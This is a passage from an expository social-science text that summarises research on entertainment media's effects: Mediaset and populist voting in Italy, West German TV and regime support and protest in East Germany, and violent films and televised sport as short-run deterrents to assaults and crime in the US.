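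### The vote for Berlusconi and then for Five Star

Forza Italia was a populist party, meaning it claimed to speak for ordinary people against a self-serving political class. Berlusconi presented himself as an outsider, spoke simply and kept his programme vague. The table gives the estimated effects of a stronger early signal on his party's vote and on turnout, in percentage points.

| Election | Forza Italia | Turnout |
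|---|---|---|
| 1994 | +0.85 | +0.34 |
| 1996 | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| 2001 | +0.83 | +0.37 |
| 2006 | +0.95 | +0.26 |
| 2008 | +1.02 | +0.21 |
| 2013 | +0.20 | +0.51 |

The gain for Forza Italia is too large to put down to chance in each of the first five elections. It's striking that it lasted until 2008, since by 1990 almost everyone had the network and the early towns had only a few more years of it. Durante and colleagues estimate that by then towns reached before 1985 had received Mediaset for about seven years on average, and later ones for about four. On the assumption that each year of exposure adds the same amount, the total effect of the network in the 1980s was:

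0.85 ÷ 3 years ≈ 0.28 points per year

0.28 × 5.5 years for the average Italian ≈ 1.5 points

If those votes had otherwise gone to the main rival, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer of the 463 district seats that the two main coalitions contested in 1994, and 61 fewer in 1996. These seat figures also depend on the strong assumption of equal yearly effects.

By 2013 the advantage for Forza Italia had disappeared, but towns with an early signal gave about half a percentage point more of their vote to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by the former comedian Beppe Grillo. Many Italians placed it on the left, and it had long criticised Berlusconi's conduct, but both parties were hostile to professional politicians and used plain language. The Five Star estimate is less secure than the results for Forza Italia because it comes from a single election and has a margin of error from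 just above zero to about one point. It hardly changes after accounting for broadband access, which was also associated with support for Five Star.

Survey answers also point to populism more than to conservatism. People in places with a stronger early signal were 6 percentage points more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote, a view 70 percent of respondents held. They were also 4 points more likely to say that immigrants steal jobs. But they were no more likely to oppose abortion, same-sex couples' rights or the legal recognition of unmarried couples.

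Turnout did not fall in the towns that got the signal early. If anything, it was slightly higher, although the difference is clearly distinguishable from zero only in 2013. Gentzkow found that television lowered turnout in the United States, where it drew people away from newspapers and radio. Italians with Mediaset still had RAI's news, which may be why they kept voting. If turnout fell everywhere, this comparison could miss it, because the towns that got the signal late also had Mediaset by 1994.

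### Children and pensioners

In surveys taken between 1994 and 2013, a stronger early signal made people about 3 points more likely to vote for Forza Italia. The effect was 7.8 points among people who were under 10 in 1985 and 9.8 among those who were 55 or older, with no clear effect on anyone in between. These figures are much larger than the municipal estimate of 0.85 but less precise, because they come from small groups of respondents.

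Durante and colleagues note that children and older people were the most likely to watch five or more hours a day. But viewing time can't be the whole explanation. In their 1983 figures, people aged 10 to 24 watched 3.1 hours a day on average, slightly more than the over-55s, yet early access had no clear effect on how they voted.

Habit probably explains the effect among older people. When Mediaset introduced newscasts in 1991, people who had been 55 or older in 1985 were 17 percentage points more likely to get their news mainly from Mediaset if they lived where the early signal was stronger. Those newscasts strongly favoured Berlusconi. Entertainment had built an audience that later watched partisan news, and that news may account for most of the effect on older people's votes.

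This matters more than it first appears, because few of the children could vote in 1994. People who had been under 10 in 1985 made up about 3 percent of voters that year, while those who had been 55 or older made up 21 percent. Multiplying each share by the effect for its age group gives:

1994: older group 0.21 × 9.8 ≈ 2.0 points; younger group 0.03 × 7.8 ≈ 0.2 points

2006: older group 0.08 × 9.8 ≈ 0.8 points; younger group 0.14 × 7.8 ≈ 1.1 points

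On these figures, about nine tenths of Berlusconi's extra votes in 1994 came from older people, who probably supported him in good part because of his news programmes. The direct effect of growing up with entertainment television became important only later, as the children reached voting age. The advantage lasted so long partly because these young voters replaced the old ones. By 2013 the youngest members of the older group were 83, so the Five Star vote is more likely to reflect the effect on those who watched as children.

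As adults, those children did worse on tests and took less part in public life, though they did not become especially loyal to Mediaset's news. In a 2012 international survey of adult skills, a stronger early signal lowered their numeracy scores by about 17 points, from an average of 253, and their literacy scores by about 13. The margin of error for the numeracy result runs from about 2 points to 32, and the literacy result could be due to chance. Those exposed as children were also 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 percentage points less likely to belong to an association such as a party, union or cooperative. People who first had access at later ages showed no comparable losses.

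Durante and colleagues also studied a much larger sample, 1.36 million men born between 1973 and 1978, using results from the psychological examination that young Italian men had to take for conscription until 2005. A stronger early Mediaset signal lowered the average score, about 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, by only 0.02 to 0.05. But the share of men who scored too low to serve rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, from a base of 2.4 percent. Mediaset therefore seems to have had little effect on the average boy but a more serious effect on boys who were already struggling.

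Census counts of voluntary associations, which do not rely on self-reports, also show weaker civic life. In 1981, the number of associations per head was unrelated to the strength of the signal that towns would have in 1985. In both 1991 and 2001, towns where the signal had been stronger had fewer associations per head. Associations had multiplied across the country since 1981, so towns with early access had gained fewer than other towns but had not necessarily lost any.

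Durante and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, closer to the Roman idea of buying popularity with games: early viewers might have voted for Berlusconi because they knew him better or were grateful for their favourite programmes. But over 90 percent of Italians knew who he was when he entered politics, with no difference between towns that got Mediaset early and those that got it late. Early viewers did not rate him clearly higher overall, or find him noticeably more honest or sincere. Gratitude to Berlusconi also would not easily explain votes for Five Star.

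### Weaker skills or different values

Durante and colleagues argue that adults with weaker skills and less interest in public life were more open to simple political messages, and that Forza Italia was well placed to attract them. On a readability scale from 0 to 100, its manifestos scored about 6 points higher than those of other parties, and Berlusconi used a larger share of everyday words on television than other politicians did. Grillo's speech was similar. Forza Italia and Grillo's Five Star Movement, the two parties that gained from Mediaset, also did worst in towns with more education and more associations. In an earlier version of the study, Durante and colleagues found that early access to Mediaset raised support for Forza Italia more among less educated voters.

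Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, propose instead that the programmes promoted particular values, which led to the political attitudes. Using a 2006 survey, they found that early access to Mediaset had larger and more reliable effects on people's values than on the political attitudes in the original study. Their explanation is plausible, because a viewer could learn from *Dallas* to admire rich businessmen, and vote for one, without getting worse at reading or arithmetic.

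A large effect on values does not show that values changed votes. By 2006 Berlusconi had been in politics for twelve years, so some of his supporters may have adopted the party's values after they began supporting it. The values explanation also fits the age pattern poorly, since teenagers watched a lot of television and were presumably still forming their outlook, yet their votes did not clearly change. It does not explain why more conscripts failed the army's test, either.

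The skills explanation has a similar gap. The fall in the average conscript's score is small, and the evidence that weaker skills changed votes comes mainly from comparing which parties did well in less educated towns. Both changes may have happened at once. The evidence that early access had a lasting effect on children is stronger than the evidence about which part of that effect changed their votes. In the American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019), Durante partly combines skill and culture, suggesting that television made viewers receptive to politicians who spoke in the same simple language.

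### No reward for the governing parties

If entertainment made people content with whoever was in power, it should have helped the parties in Craxi's coalition, which had governed Italy for years when his decree saved the network. In 1983, when Mediaset still reached only about 14 percent of Italians, a stronger 1985 signal was associated with 0.39 points more support for the coalition. The difference was 0.42 points in 1987 and −0.21 in 1992. None of these estimates is distinguishable from zero, so there is no clear evidence that support for the coalition grew as its voters watched more entertainment, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain of about a point in 1987.

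Corruption scandals, not television viewers, then destroyed the coalition in 1992 and 1993. In the election that followed, towns with early access to Mediaset gave extra support to the outsider who took the coalition's place. Many of the children who grew up with the network later lost interest in politics, but people with little interest in politics can still vote against politicians they distrust. Lower engagement therefore did not protect the established parties, though it may have made voters easier for a newcomer to win over.

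Once in office, Berlusconi does seem to have benefited from his network. When he stood for re-election in 2006, having been prime minister since 2001, his party still did almost a percentage point better where the early signal had been stronger, though his coalition narrowly lost. In 2013, the advantage in those areas passed to Five Star, which took a quarter of the national vote, while both the coalition Berlusconi had led and its main rival on the left suffered heavy losses.

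## West German television and support for the East German regime

Unlike Italians, East Germans could not vote out their government, and the ruling party also controlled their newspapers, jobs and travel, so they had more hardship to escape through entertainment. East Germany is also a good place to look for the escapism effect because most people there could watch television from a richer, freer country in their own language, while a minority could not.

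### The valley of the clueless

West Germany's two public stations, ARD and ZDF, broadcast from powerful transmitters along the border and in West Berlin. By the 1980s, 85 to 90 percent of East Germans watched them regularly. Bursztyn and Cantoni, in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (2016), describe East German television as a drab mixture of propaganda and Soviet films. They estimate that about a tenth of the population could receive nothing else. These people lived in the far northeast, beyond the transmitters' range, or in the southeast around Dresden, where distance and mountains cut off the signal.

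Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka (2026) recount in *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany* that these areas became known as the "valley of the clueless". People joked that ARD stood for *Außer Rügen und Dresden* ("except Rügen and Dresden"). Rügen is an island in the northeast.

Most Western scholars and officials assumed that West German broadcasts weakened the East German regime. West German television carried uncensored news, and political programmes such as *Kontraste* and *Kennzeichen D* covered East Germany in some depth. Its advertisements and serials also showed how much better West Germans lived.

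German media researchers had suggested two ways the broadcasts might have helped the regime instead. One was deterrence, since reports of unemployment, crime and drug abuse in the West could have made East Germany look better by comparison. The other was escapism. East German towns had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and the historian Stefan Wolle wrote that East Germans "collectively emigrated" each night in front of their screens.

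### A secret survey

In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller tested these ideas with a survey by East Germany's state-run Central Institute for Youth Research, which advised the authorities on youth policy. The institute questioned 3,564 people in eight of the country's fifteen districts between November 1988 and February 1989. Most were in their teens or twenties. Party officials had to approve the questionnaire, and researchers outside the regime saw the answers only after reunification.

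Respondents used a scale from 1 to 4 to rate how much they agreed that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, that they felt closely attached to East Germany, and that political power was exercised in ways consistent with their views.

People who watched West German television and people who never did gave nearly the same answers, but self-selection makes this comparison unreliable. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used residence in the Dresden district as an instrumental variable. Among those who answered the question about viewing, the shares who ever watched were:

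outside Dresden: 2,700 of 2,746, or 98 percent

in Dresden: 236 of 734, or 32 percent

difference: 66 percentage points

The next step is to compare support for the regime. On attachment to East Germany, the published estimate implies that the average answer was about 0.143 points higher outside Dresden than inside it. As in the example of the two towns, dividing this by the gap in viewing gives the effect of watching:

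0.143 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.22 points

The table shows this effect for all three statements, first unadjusted and then adjusted for age, sex, education, occupation, income, family situation and parents' occupations.

| Statement | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Closely attached to East Germany | +0.22 | +0.26 |
| Power exercised in ways consistent with my views | +0.16 | +0.19 |

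Kern and Hainmueller describe the adjusted effects as a rise of 11 to 15 percent in support. They seem to have counted the lowest answer as zero, because on a scale that starts at 1, the same effects are about 7 to 9 percent of the average answer. The effects are equivalent to between one in five and one in four of the people affected moving up one step, for example from "largely agree" to "fully agree". The result for attachment is the most secure, with a margin of error from about 0.11 to 0.40, compared with about 0.03 to 0.37 for the Marxist-Leninist worldview.

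The calculation counts anyone who watched at all as a viewer. Nearly half of Dresden's viewers watched less than once a week, whereas about two thirds of respondents elsewhere watched every day. Counting people who watched less than once a week as non-viewers gave much the same result.

### Escapism or deterrence

About 1,150 of the respondents also answered questions that help distinguish between the two explanations. West German television raised satisfaction with the available leisure activities by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, from an average near 3. If deterrence were the explanation, viewers should have felt less attached to West Germany. They did, by a little under 0.2 points on a similar scale, but this difference could be due to chance.

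These answers favour escapism over deterrence, which is consistent with East Germans' repeated requests to their own broadcaster's researchers for more entertainment and less politics. However, people with better television were happier with their leisure, as one would expect, and the survey does not show that the people whose leisure improved were the same people who became more supportive of the regime. The signal also carried news, so the role of entertainment is an inference.

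Viewers may also have become more indifferent to politics, which a survey could record as mild support. *Mixed Signals from the West*, by Hartmann and Andrea Bernini, draws partly on the same survey and finds that East Germans with access to Western television completed about 0.41 fewer years of education. In surveys after reunification, they also showed less interest in politics. Hartmann and Bernini's explanation is that Western programmes made the socialist values taught in East German schools less appealing, and so made the schooling less appealing too. The same programmes seem unlikely to have made anyone a more convinced Marxist, but a young man who had stopped caring about ideology might still have ticked "largely agree".

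### Applications to leave

Applying to leave East Germany was much riskier than answering a survey. Applicants could lose their jobs and passports, and some faced prosecution. In 1988, the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of 7.45 across the eight districts in the survey.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because much besides television must have affected the application rates. East Berlin, with excellent reception, had 11.8 applications per 1,000, while Schwerin, also with good reception, had 2.4. Dresden may have had many applicants partly because it was a large city, like Berlin and Leipzig.

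Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared counties within the Dresden district, where three had full reception, six had partial reception and seven had none. (They combined two neighbouring counties whose records were not separate.) In every year from 1985 to 1988, application rates were highest in the counties without a signal, lower in those with partial reception and lowest in those with full reception. Over the four years, the average was 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents in counties without a signal and 2.82 in the others. The comparison covers only sixteen counties, which could have differed in other ways, but the consistent pattern would be expected if television made people less eager to leave.

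### What the officials believed

The regime at first treated West German television as enemy propaganda. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, party youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials pointed at the West. The campaign was so unpopular that the authorities soon gave it up, and they banned viewing only for soldiers and police. By 1984, 40 percent of households shared large community aerials, many of which carried Western channels.

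People in areas with poor reception then began putting up satellite dishes smuggled in from West Germany or Hungary. The postal department, which enforced the ban on private dishes, fined the owners and made them take the dishes down, but the owners later put them back up. In March 1988 the department told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that demands for satellite reception were becoming "more and more brazen".

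Local officials often took the residents' side. When the department ordered the removal of a dish that served 4,000 households in Marienberg, mass protests followed, and local party officials recommended leaving it in place. In Weissenberg, the mayor and party officials reported that residents had become "much more content" since a dish brought them West German television, and that everyone there who had applied to leave the country had since withdrawn the application.

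In August 1988 the Politburo lifted nearly all restrictions on private satellite dishes. Six months later the Dresden district had 203 registered dishes and 250 pending applications. The leadership apparently considered building relay stations to carry the West German signal to Dresden.

Kern and Hainmueller read these records as evidence that the regime had come to see Western television as a source of stability. The Weissenberg report supports this reading, although a mayor who wanted to keep the town's dish had good reason to tell his superiors that it made people content. The records are clearer evidence that officials feared removing a dish would anger people. People may protest when they lose their entertainment even if having it does little to stop them from protesting about other things.

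### Was Dresden different?

If people in Dresden disliked the regime for some other reason, it would be wrong to attribute the difference to television. But the district did not stand out from the others on 24 measures of living conditions in 1988, including housing, pollution, crime, consumption and the supply of doctors. It also did not stand out in the state elections of 1946, which were reasonably free and took place before anyone had television.

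Housing was scarce and the state closely controlled jobs, so East Germans moved between counties only about once every 64 years on average. This makes it unlikely that Dresden's population differed because people who wanted Western television had moved away.

Dresden was also far from West Germany, which could have affected opinion by reducing personal visits. Contact with West Germans seems to have turned people against the regime. Stegmann (2018), in *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, studied areas near the border that West Germans could visit more easily under simpler rules agreed in 1972. These areas had more visitors than others just outside the scheme, and their residents were later less attached to the values the regime promoted. Fewer visits should therefore have made Dresden more loyal, so they cannot easily explain why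 it was less loyal.

A harder problem is that the main survey included only one district without reception, Dresden. Even a large sample there cannot fully separate the effect of having no Western television from the effects of anything else peculiar to Dresden. To address this, Kern and Hainmueller used a 1984 survey that included 167 people in Greifswald, a northeastern town where most residents also had no Western television. With Greifswald in place of Dresden, they again found that Western television increased support for the regime. The sample is small, but Greifswald is at the other end of the country from Dresden, which makes a purely local explanation less likely.

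The Greifswald check also helps address the concern that respondents hid their views. The institute handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups, such as lecture classes, and collected them in a sealed urn. Many respondents criticised the regime, and about a third disagreed that power was exercised in ways consistent with their views. Some must still have been cautious, but this would distort the estimate only if people without Western television were more candid than people with it, and there is no obvious reason they would have been.

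None of these checks accounts for resentment. People in Dresden knew that most of the country could watch Western television, and many were angry that they could not. Some of the difference in support may therefore have come from this anger rather than from Western television making viewers elsewhere more content. If so, the study shows that a government loses support when some people lack entertainment that others have, but it overstates how much support a government gains when everyone has it.

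It is also uncertain how far the result applies to older people. Half the respondents were between 18 and 26, and the institute was not allowed to survey the wider population. The people who applied to leave and the residents of Weissenberg included older East Germans, so the effect was probably not limited to the young. But in Italy the effects of early access to commercial television differed greatly by age, and nobody has comparable survey evidence for older East Germans.

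### The revolution

The last questionnaires came back in February 1989, when the regime still looked like one of the most stable in Eastern Europe. In May, Hungary began to open its border with Austria, and over the summer thousands of East Germans on holiday in Hungary escaped to the West. Mass protests followed in the autumn. The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November, and free elections took place the following March.

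If escapism had kept people off the streets, there should have been fewer protests where West German television was available. One reason to expect this was that people who had applied to leave the country led many of the first protests, and the counties with reception in the Dresden district had produced fewer such applicants. But many scholars expected more protests where people could watch West German television, because state media first ignored the demonstrations and West German news was often the only credible way to learn that others were protesting without being punished.

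Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015), in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest*, tested both possibilities with a record of protests in every county. They collected data on 2,734 protests that took place between September 1989 and March 1990, mostly from interior ministry and secret police files, as they explain in *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (Good Authority, 2015). They used a model of the terrain and transmitters to work out which counties had a signal. They then estimated how likely a county was to have a protest at any given time, adjusting for more than 20 local characteristics, including economic conditions and social ties.

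Access to West German television made no detectable difference to protest in East German counties. This held before and after the Wall fell, for a county's first protest and for later ones, and when the comparison was limited to closely matched counties. *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes* (Kern 2011) had earlier compared counties and found the same. It also drew on a survey of college students, in which those who watched West German television were no more likely to have protested.

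The results don't rule out that television contributed to the revolution. News of a demonstration in Leipzig could reach Dresden by telephone or through relatives within a day. If the broadcasts encouraged protest across the whole country, comparing counties would not reveal the effect. The news may also have brought some people out to protest while the entertainment kept others at home, so that the two effects cancelled out.

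Studies that follow events over time suggest that news coverage mattered. Grdešić (2014), in *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990*, found that West German coverage of protests was associated with an increase in protest during the first phase of the revolution. But growing protests also attract more coverage, so it is hard to tell which came first.

In *Repression Will Be Televised*, Paula compared individual towns day by day and found that when West German television reported a crackdown on a protest, protest became more likely in the country as a whole but less likely in nearby communities, where people had most reason to be afraid. Unreported crackdowns did not affect the spread of protest. According to the introduction to Buhl (1990), an early study of Western news and the revolution, the news accelerated the revolution but did not start it.

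Personal contact is more clearly connected with protest. In the border areas that Stegmann studied, the easier visiting rules brought 13.5 percent more visitors from the West and were followed by 25 percent more days of protest in 1989. Places on both sides of the boundary could receive West German television, so television cannot explain the difference. Crabtree and colleagues had similarly found that protest in the uprising of June 1953 was no more likely to spread where RIAS, an American radio station in West Berlin, had a strong signal. Observers in both East and West had blamed the station for the uprising.

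### When the news contradicted the regime

East German state news may have begun to hurt the regime as the crisis grew. In the summer and autumn of 1989, West German television showed East Germans escaping and demonstrating while state television played down or distorted the same events. In *Sometimes Less is More*, a study for the American Journal of Political Science, Gläßel and Paula (2020) examined 17,551 ratings of East German state media from weekly surveys that year. They combined the ratings with a daily record of what West German news reported and maps of where people could receive it.

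Gläßel and Paula found that blatant censorship brought strong disapproval of East German state news among people who had access to the Western version. Viewers who had just seen crowds at the West German embassy in Prague on West German television could tell that the East German bulletin was leaving them out, while viewers in Dresden, where Western broadcasts were hard to receive, often could not. The ratings concerned the media, and people who despise the evening news may not protest, but a regime that loses its audience's trust also loses a means of persuading people not to.

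This finding is compatible with the survey from the previous winter. In calm times, most people watched Western channels for entertainment, and little in the political news required a response. When thousands of their fellow citizens started leaving, the same channels became a source of urgent news. Demand for uncensored information can otherwise be low, as Chen and Yang (2018), whom Stegmann cites, argue from experiments with internet access in China.

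Western television also had effects that outlasted the regime. Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2017), in *Media content's role in the making of a democrat*, found that in the decade after reunification, places that had received it tended to have higher turnout and fewer votes for extremist parties. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka counted murders, attempted murders and arson attacks against foreigners between January 1991 and June 1993. Counties that had received Western television had about 1.9 fewer such crimes per 100,000 residents than similar counties that had not, a large difference given that the average was 1.7.

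Amusement probably does not explain either result, because by then the whole country had the same channels. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka suggest that years of seeing foreigners and foreign countries on screen had reduced prejudice, though they could not test this directly. Higher turnout is hard to reconcile with the lower political interest Hartmann reports, unless people voted out of habit or a sense of duty.

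### Contentment without stability

West German television probably made young East Germans somewhat more content with their country but did little to protect its government. The gain in support was modest. About five in six people in the 1988–89 survey watched Western television, yet one in five did not feel closely attached to East Germany. Some of the most important demonstrations took place in Leipzig, which had good reception.

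People's contentment also depends on what alternatives they think they have. A student who told the institute in January 1989 that she felt attached to East Germany was describing a life she expected to continue for decades. Western television made that life more bearable, but it did not give her a reason to defend the regime once a different life became possible. By October she had seen people leave through Hungary and crowds march without being shot. With each demonstration, she saw how many others wanted change, and joining the next one seemed less dangerous.

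A government that relies on entertainment is therefore most at risk when circumstances change quickly. Its surveys may give little warning even if they are accurate, because they measure how people feel about the regime when those people see no way to escape it. In March 1990, thirteen months after the survey ended, three quarters of East German voters chose parties that supported reunification with West Germany.

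## Violent films, televised sport and crime on the same day

The effects of television on voting, community groups and political opinions took years to build up, but an evening's entertainment can affect violence by individuals within hours. Many American police forces record the hour of each assault, so researchers can compare nights when millions of people are at the cinema with nights when few are.

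### What happens in the laboratory

Many psychologists once expected violent entertainment to calm people by giving them an outlet for aggression, much as Aristotle thought tragedy worked on Greek audiences. Experiments since the 1960s have found little sign of this. In a typical experiment, as Dahl and DellaVigna describe it, psychologists show some children or students five to ten minutes of extreme violence and others something non-violent. Those who watch the violence behave much more aggressively straight afterwards. Because the psychologists decide who sees which clip, this is good evidence that the violent clip caused the difference.

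Aggression in a laboratory has to be fairly harmless, though. In *Football Fan Aggression*, researchers showed football supporters a summary of a match their team had lost to its main rival, then let them add hot sauce to a sample that a fan of the rival team had to eat. Someone who adds a lot of sauce may never hit anybody, because in the experiment the researchers offer him the sauce and he doesn't risk arrest or a punch in return.

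People at the cinema also differ from volunteers in an experiment because they have chosen the film and see the whole story, in which the police may catch the killer, instead of only the most violent scenes.

### Ten years of weekends

Dahl and DellaVigna studied every weekend from January 1995 to December 2004. They estimated the daily audience of each film by dividing its takings by the average ticket price. Volunteers at a website for parents had rated nearly all the films for violence on a scale from 0 to 10. Films rated 8 or more, such as *Hannibal*, counted as strongly violent. Those rated 5 to 7, such as *Spider-Man*, counted as mildly violent, and the rest, such as *Runaway Bride*, as non-violent. The audience for strongly violent films ranged from almost no one on some weekends to more than 12 million people on others.

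The crime figures cover 2.3 million assaults, including threats, that 1,781 local police forces reported to a national database. An average weekend day had 1,454 assaults. Dahl and DellaVigna counted assaults between midnight and 6 a.m. as part of the previous day, to match them with the films people had seen that evening.

Simply comparing days is misleading because cinemas are busiest in summer and on holidays, when assaults are also more common. Adjusting only for the year, Dahl and DellaVigna found that each additional million viewers of strongly violent films was associated with 3.2 percent more assaults. An additional million viewers of non-violent films was also associated with 0.8 percent more, though films such as romantic comedies are unlikely to cause violence. When they adjusted for the day of the week, the time of year and public holidays, they found that larger audiences for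 violent films were associated with fewer assaults.

Rain is another problem, because it encourages people to go to the cinema and keeps them off the streets. Dahl and DellaVigna adjusted for the weather and for major television events. They also used an instrumental variable, predicting a film's audience each weekend from its audience the following weekend. This works because audiences shrink at a fairly predictable rate after a film opens. If films of a certain kind usually lose half their audience each week, one that draws 3 million people next weekend should have drawn about 6 million this weekend. A storm on Saturday might have pushed the actual audience up to 7 million, but the prediction stays at 6 million because the storm is over by the following week. Comparing assaults with predicted audiences therefore removes most of the storm's influence.

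This method would fail if something lasting both weekends affected both crime and cinema-going. But Dahl and DellaVigna got very similar results when they predicted audiences mainly from each film's budget and the number of cinemas showing it. The table gives their main estimates of the percentage change in assaults for each additional million viewers in a day.

| Time of day | Strongly violent films | Mildly violent films | Non-violent films |
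|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. to noon | −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | −1.3 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | −1.9 | −2.1 | −0.6 |

Only the evening and night figures for violent films are clearly different from zero. For strongly violent films in the evening, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.3 percent to one of 2.3 percent. Few people watch violent films in the afternoon, and there is no effect then. If a hidden difference between weekends explained the evening and night results, it would probably have changed the afternoon figures too.

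*Hannibal* drew 10.1 million people on its opening weekend in 2001, or about 3.4 million a day. The estimates imply:

evening: 3.4 × 1.3 ≈ 4.4 percent fewer assaults

night: 3.4 × 1.9 ≈ 6.5 percent fewer assaults

By comparison, an unusually cold day reduces evening assaults by about 11 percent. Dahl and DellaVigna calculate that violent films prevented nearly 1,000 assaults on an average weekend across the United States. To reach this total, they assume the effect was the same everywhere, but the police forces in their data served less than a quarter of the population and did not include those of the largest cities.

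### Who is in the audience

Violent films seem to prevent more assaults than gentle ones because they keep more violence-prone people away from riskier evenings. Dahl and DellaVigna set this out in a model. They divide people into a group that is more prone to violence, which they call the young, and everyone else, whom they call the old. The effect of an additional viewer is:

effect = x(α₁ − σ₁) + (1 − x)(α₂ − σ₂)

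Here x is the violence-prone group's share of the audience, α is the violence people commit if they see the film, and σ is the violence they would commit if they did something else. Subscript 1 refers to the violence-prone group and 2 to everyone else.

Suppose that 1,000 violence-prone people would commit 10 assaults on an ordinary night out, 4 after a violent film and 2 after a romantic comedy, and that other people never commit any. A laboratory experiment compares the two films and finds that the violent one leads to 2 more assaults. But if violence-prone people make up 30 percent of the audience for the violent film and 5 percent of the audience for the comedy, the effects for every 1,000 viewers are:

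violent film: 0.30 × (4 − 10) = −1.8 assaults

romantic comedy: 0.05 × (2 − 10) = −0.4 assaults

The violent film prevents more than four times as many assaults, even though it leaves each violence-prone viewer more aggressive than the comedy would.

During the film itself, α is close to zero because hardly anyone commits an assault in a cinema. This is voluntary incapacitation in its purest form, and it should account for much of the fall before midnight. Dahl and DellaVigna checked whether it could be large enough. One million viewers are about one in 300 Americans. If a trip to the cinema takes up half the evening and the audience is no more violent than anyone else, assaults should fall by:

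½ × 1/300 ≈ 0.17 percent

The actual fall for strongly violent films was 1.3 percent, so potential offenders would have to be over seven times as common in the audience as in the population. Household spending diaries show some of this difference. Households headed by someone under 30 were overrepresented at strongly violent films by a factor of 2.2, and young single men by a factor of about 2.9. The rest would have to come from more violent young men being keener on violent films than other young men, which is plausible, but nobody observed it directly. The cinema may also protect potential victims, many of whom are young men too. If so, the audience need not contain quite so many potential offenders.

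The model also gives a rough measure of how much violent films arouse aggression outside the laboratory. Strongly violent films attract more young men than mildly violent ones, so they should prevent more assaults after midnight. In fact they prevented slightly fewer. Dahl and DellaVigna used online film ratings to measure how the share of young men among reviewers rises with the violence of a film, and assumed that the share of potential offenders rises in the same pattern. From non-violent to strongly violent films, the rise is 1.72 times as large as from non-violent to mildly violent ones. If violent content had no effect of its own, an additional million viewers of strongly violent films should have reduced night-time assaults by:

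0.60 + 1.72 × (2.05 − 0.60) ≈ 3.1 percent

The actual reduction was 1.9 percent, so arousal seems to have cancelled out a little over a third of the benefit. This estimate is tentative because a gap of this size could be due to chance or have other causes. For example, a man might see a mildly violent film with his girlfriend and a strongly violent one with the friends he drinks with.

### Sobriety

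The fall in assaults was larger after midnight than before it, even though arousal should be strongest just after a film ends. The most likely reason is alcohol. Almost no American cinemas served it at the time, so a man who came out at eleven had missed several hours of drinking. Police suspected alcohol or drugs in 29 percent of assaults after midnight, compared with 17 percent over the whole day.

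Dahl and DellaVigna found that violent films reduced assaults involving alcohol or drugs about one and a half times as much as other assaults. They also compared offenders just over and just under 21, the legal drinking age. After midnight, each million viewers of strongly violent films reduced assaults by people aged 21 to 24 by 3.8 percent. Assaults by those aged 17 to 20 fell by only 0.6 percent, which could have been chance. The two groups probably like similar films, but only the older group can legally drink in a bar.

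Sobriety is probably not the whole explanation, because violent films on video and DVD also reduced assaults, and people can drink while they watch at home. People may also be safer at home than in a bar because there are fewer strangers to quarrel with.

### Postponed violence and slow effects

Preventing an assault on Saturday would do little good if the offender committed it on Monday instead. Earlier research found that some of the crime suppressed by bad weather returns in the following weeks. Dahl and DellaVigna found no such return after weekends when many people watched violent films. Assaults did not rise on the following Monday and Tuesday, or one, two or three weeks later. This suggests that many assaults depend on chance meetings and that people do not postpone them.

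The same tests might have detected imitation that took a few days to appear, but they could not detect a slow change in character. If watching violent films throughout childhood made men more aggressive at 25, they would be more aggressive every weekend, whether cinemas were showing *Hannibal* or *Runaway Bride*, so comparing weekends would not reveal the change. Adjusting for differences between years would also hide a gradual national rise in violence.

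Researchers could detect slow effects in the Italian television study because some towns received the programmes several years before others. American cinemas mostly show the same blockbusters at the same time, so there is no comparable group of people who grew up without them. The estimates suggest that a ban on violent films would probably increase assaults in the weeks after it took effect, but its effects a generation later are unknown.

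### Televised games in Chicago

Dahl and DellaVigna suggested that any alcohol-free activity popular with young men should reduce crime in the short run, and that violent video games might do so despite making players more aggressive. Televised sport is a harder test because many of the young men it attracts drink while they watch and care a great deal about the result.

*Entertainment as Crime Prevention* (Copus and Laqueur, 2019) uses Chicago police reports from 2001 to 2013, which give the time of each crime. It compares each half-hour when a big game was on with the same half-hour on the same weekday in the same month when no game was on. The Bears, Chicago's American football team, usually play on Sunday but have one or two Monday games a season. The league sets the schedule long in advance, so a Monday with a Bears game should otherwise be much like any other Monday that month. The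 table gives the estimated percentage change in reported crime during a game.

| Event | All crime | Property | Violent | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Bowl (national football final) | −26 | −17 | −14 | −63 |
| Bears game on a Monday | −13 | −3 | −11 | −29 |
| Bears game on a Sunday | −3 | −1 | −1 | −17 |
| Local baseball play-off | −7 | −5 | −4 | −20 |
| Local basketball play-off | −2 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

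During the Super Bowl, Chicago had about 60 fewer crimes than on an ordinary Sunday in February. This drop probably overstates the change in offenders' behaviour, because police find most drug crimes by looking for them, and officers may have been watching the game too. Copus and Laqueur found no jump in theft reports after the game, as there should have been if victims had been too absorbed to notice thefts until it ended. As a check, they also analysed the Monday games as if they had been played on Tuesdays and, as expected, found no consistent change in crime.

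The falls are smaller partly because other football games are on television on Sundays when the Bears aren't playing, and many Chicagoans watch those instead. The Sunday estimate therefore measures the effect of replacing one game with a somewhat more popular one. An additional programme seems to have much less effect when there is already something good on.

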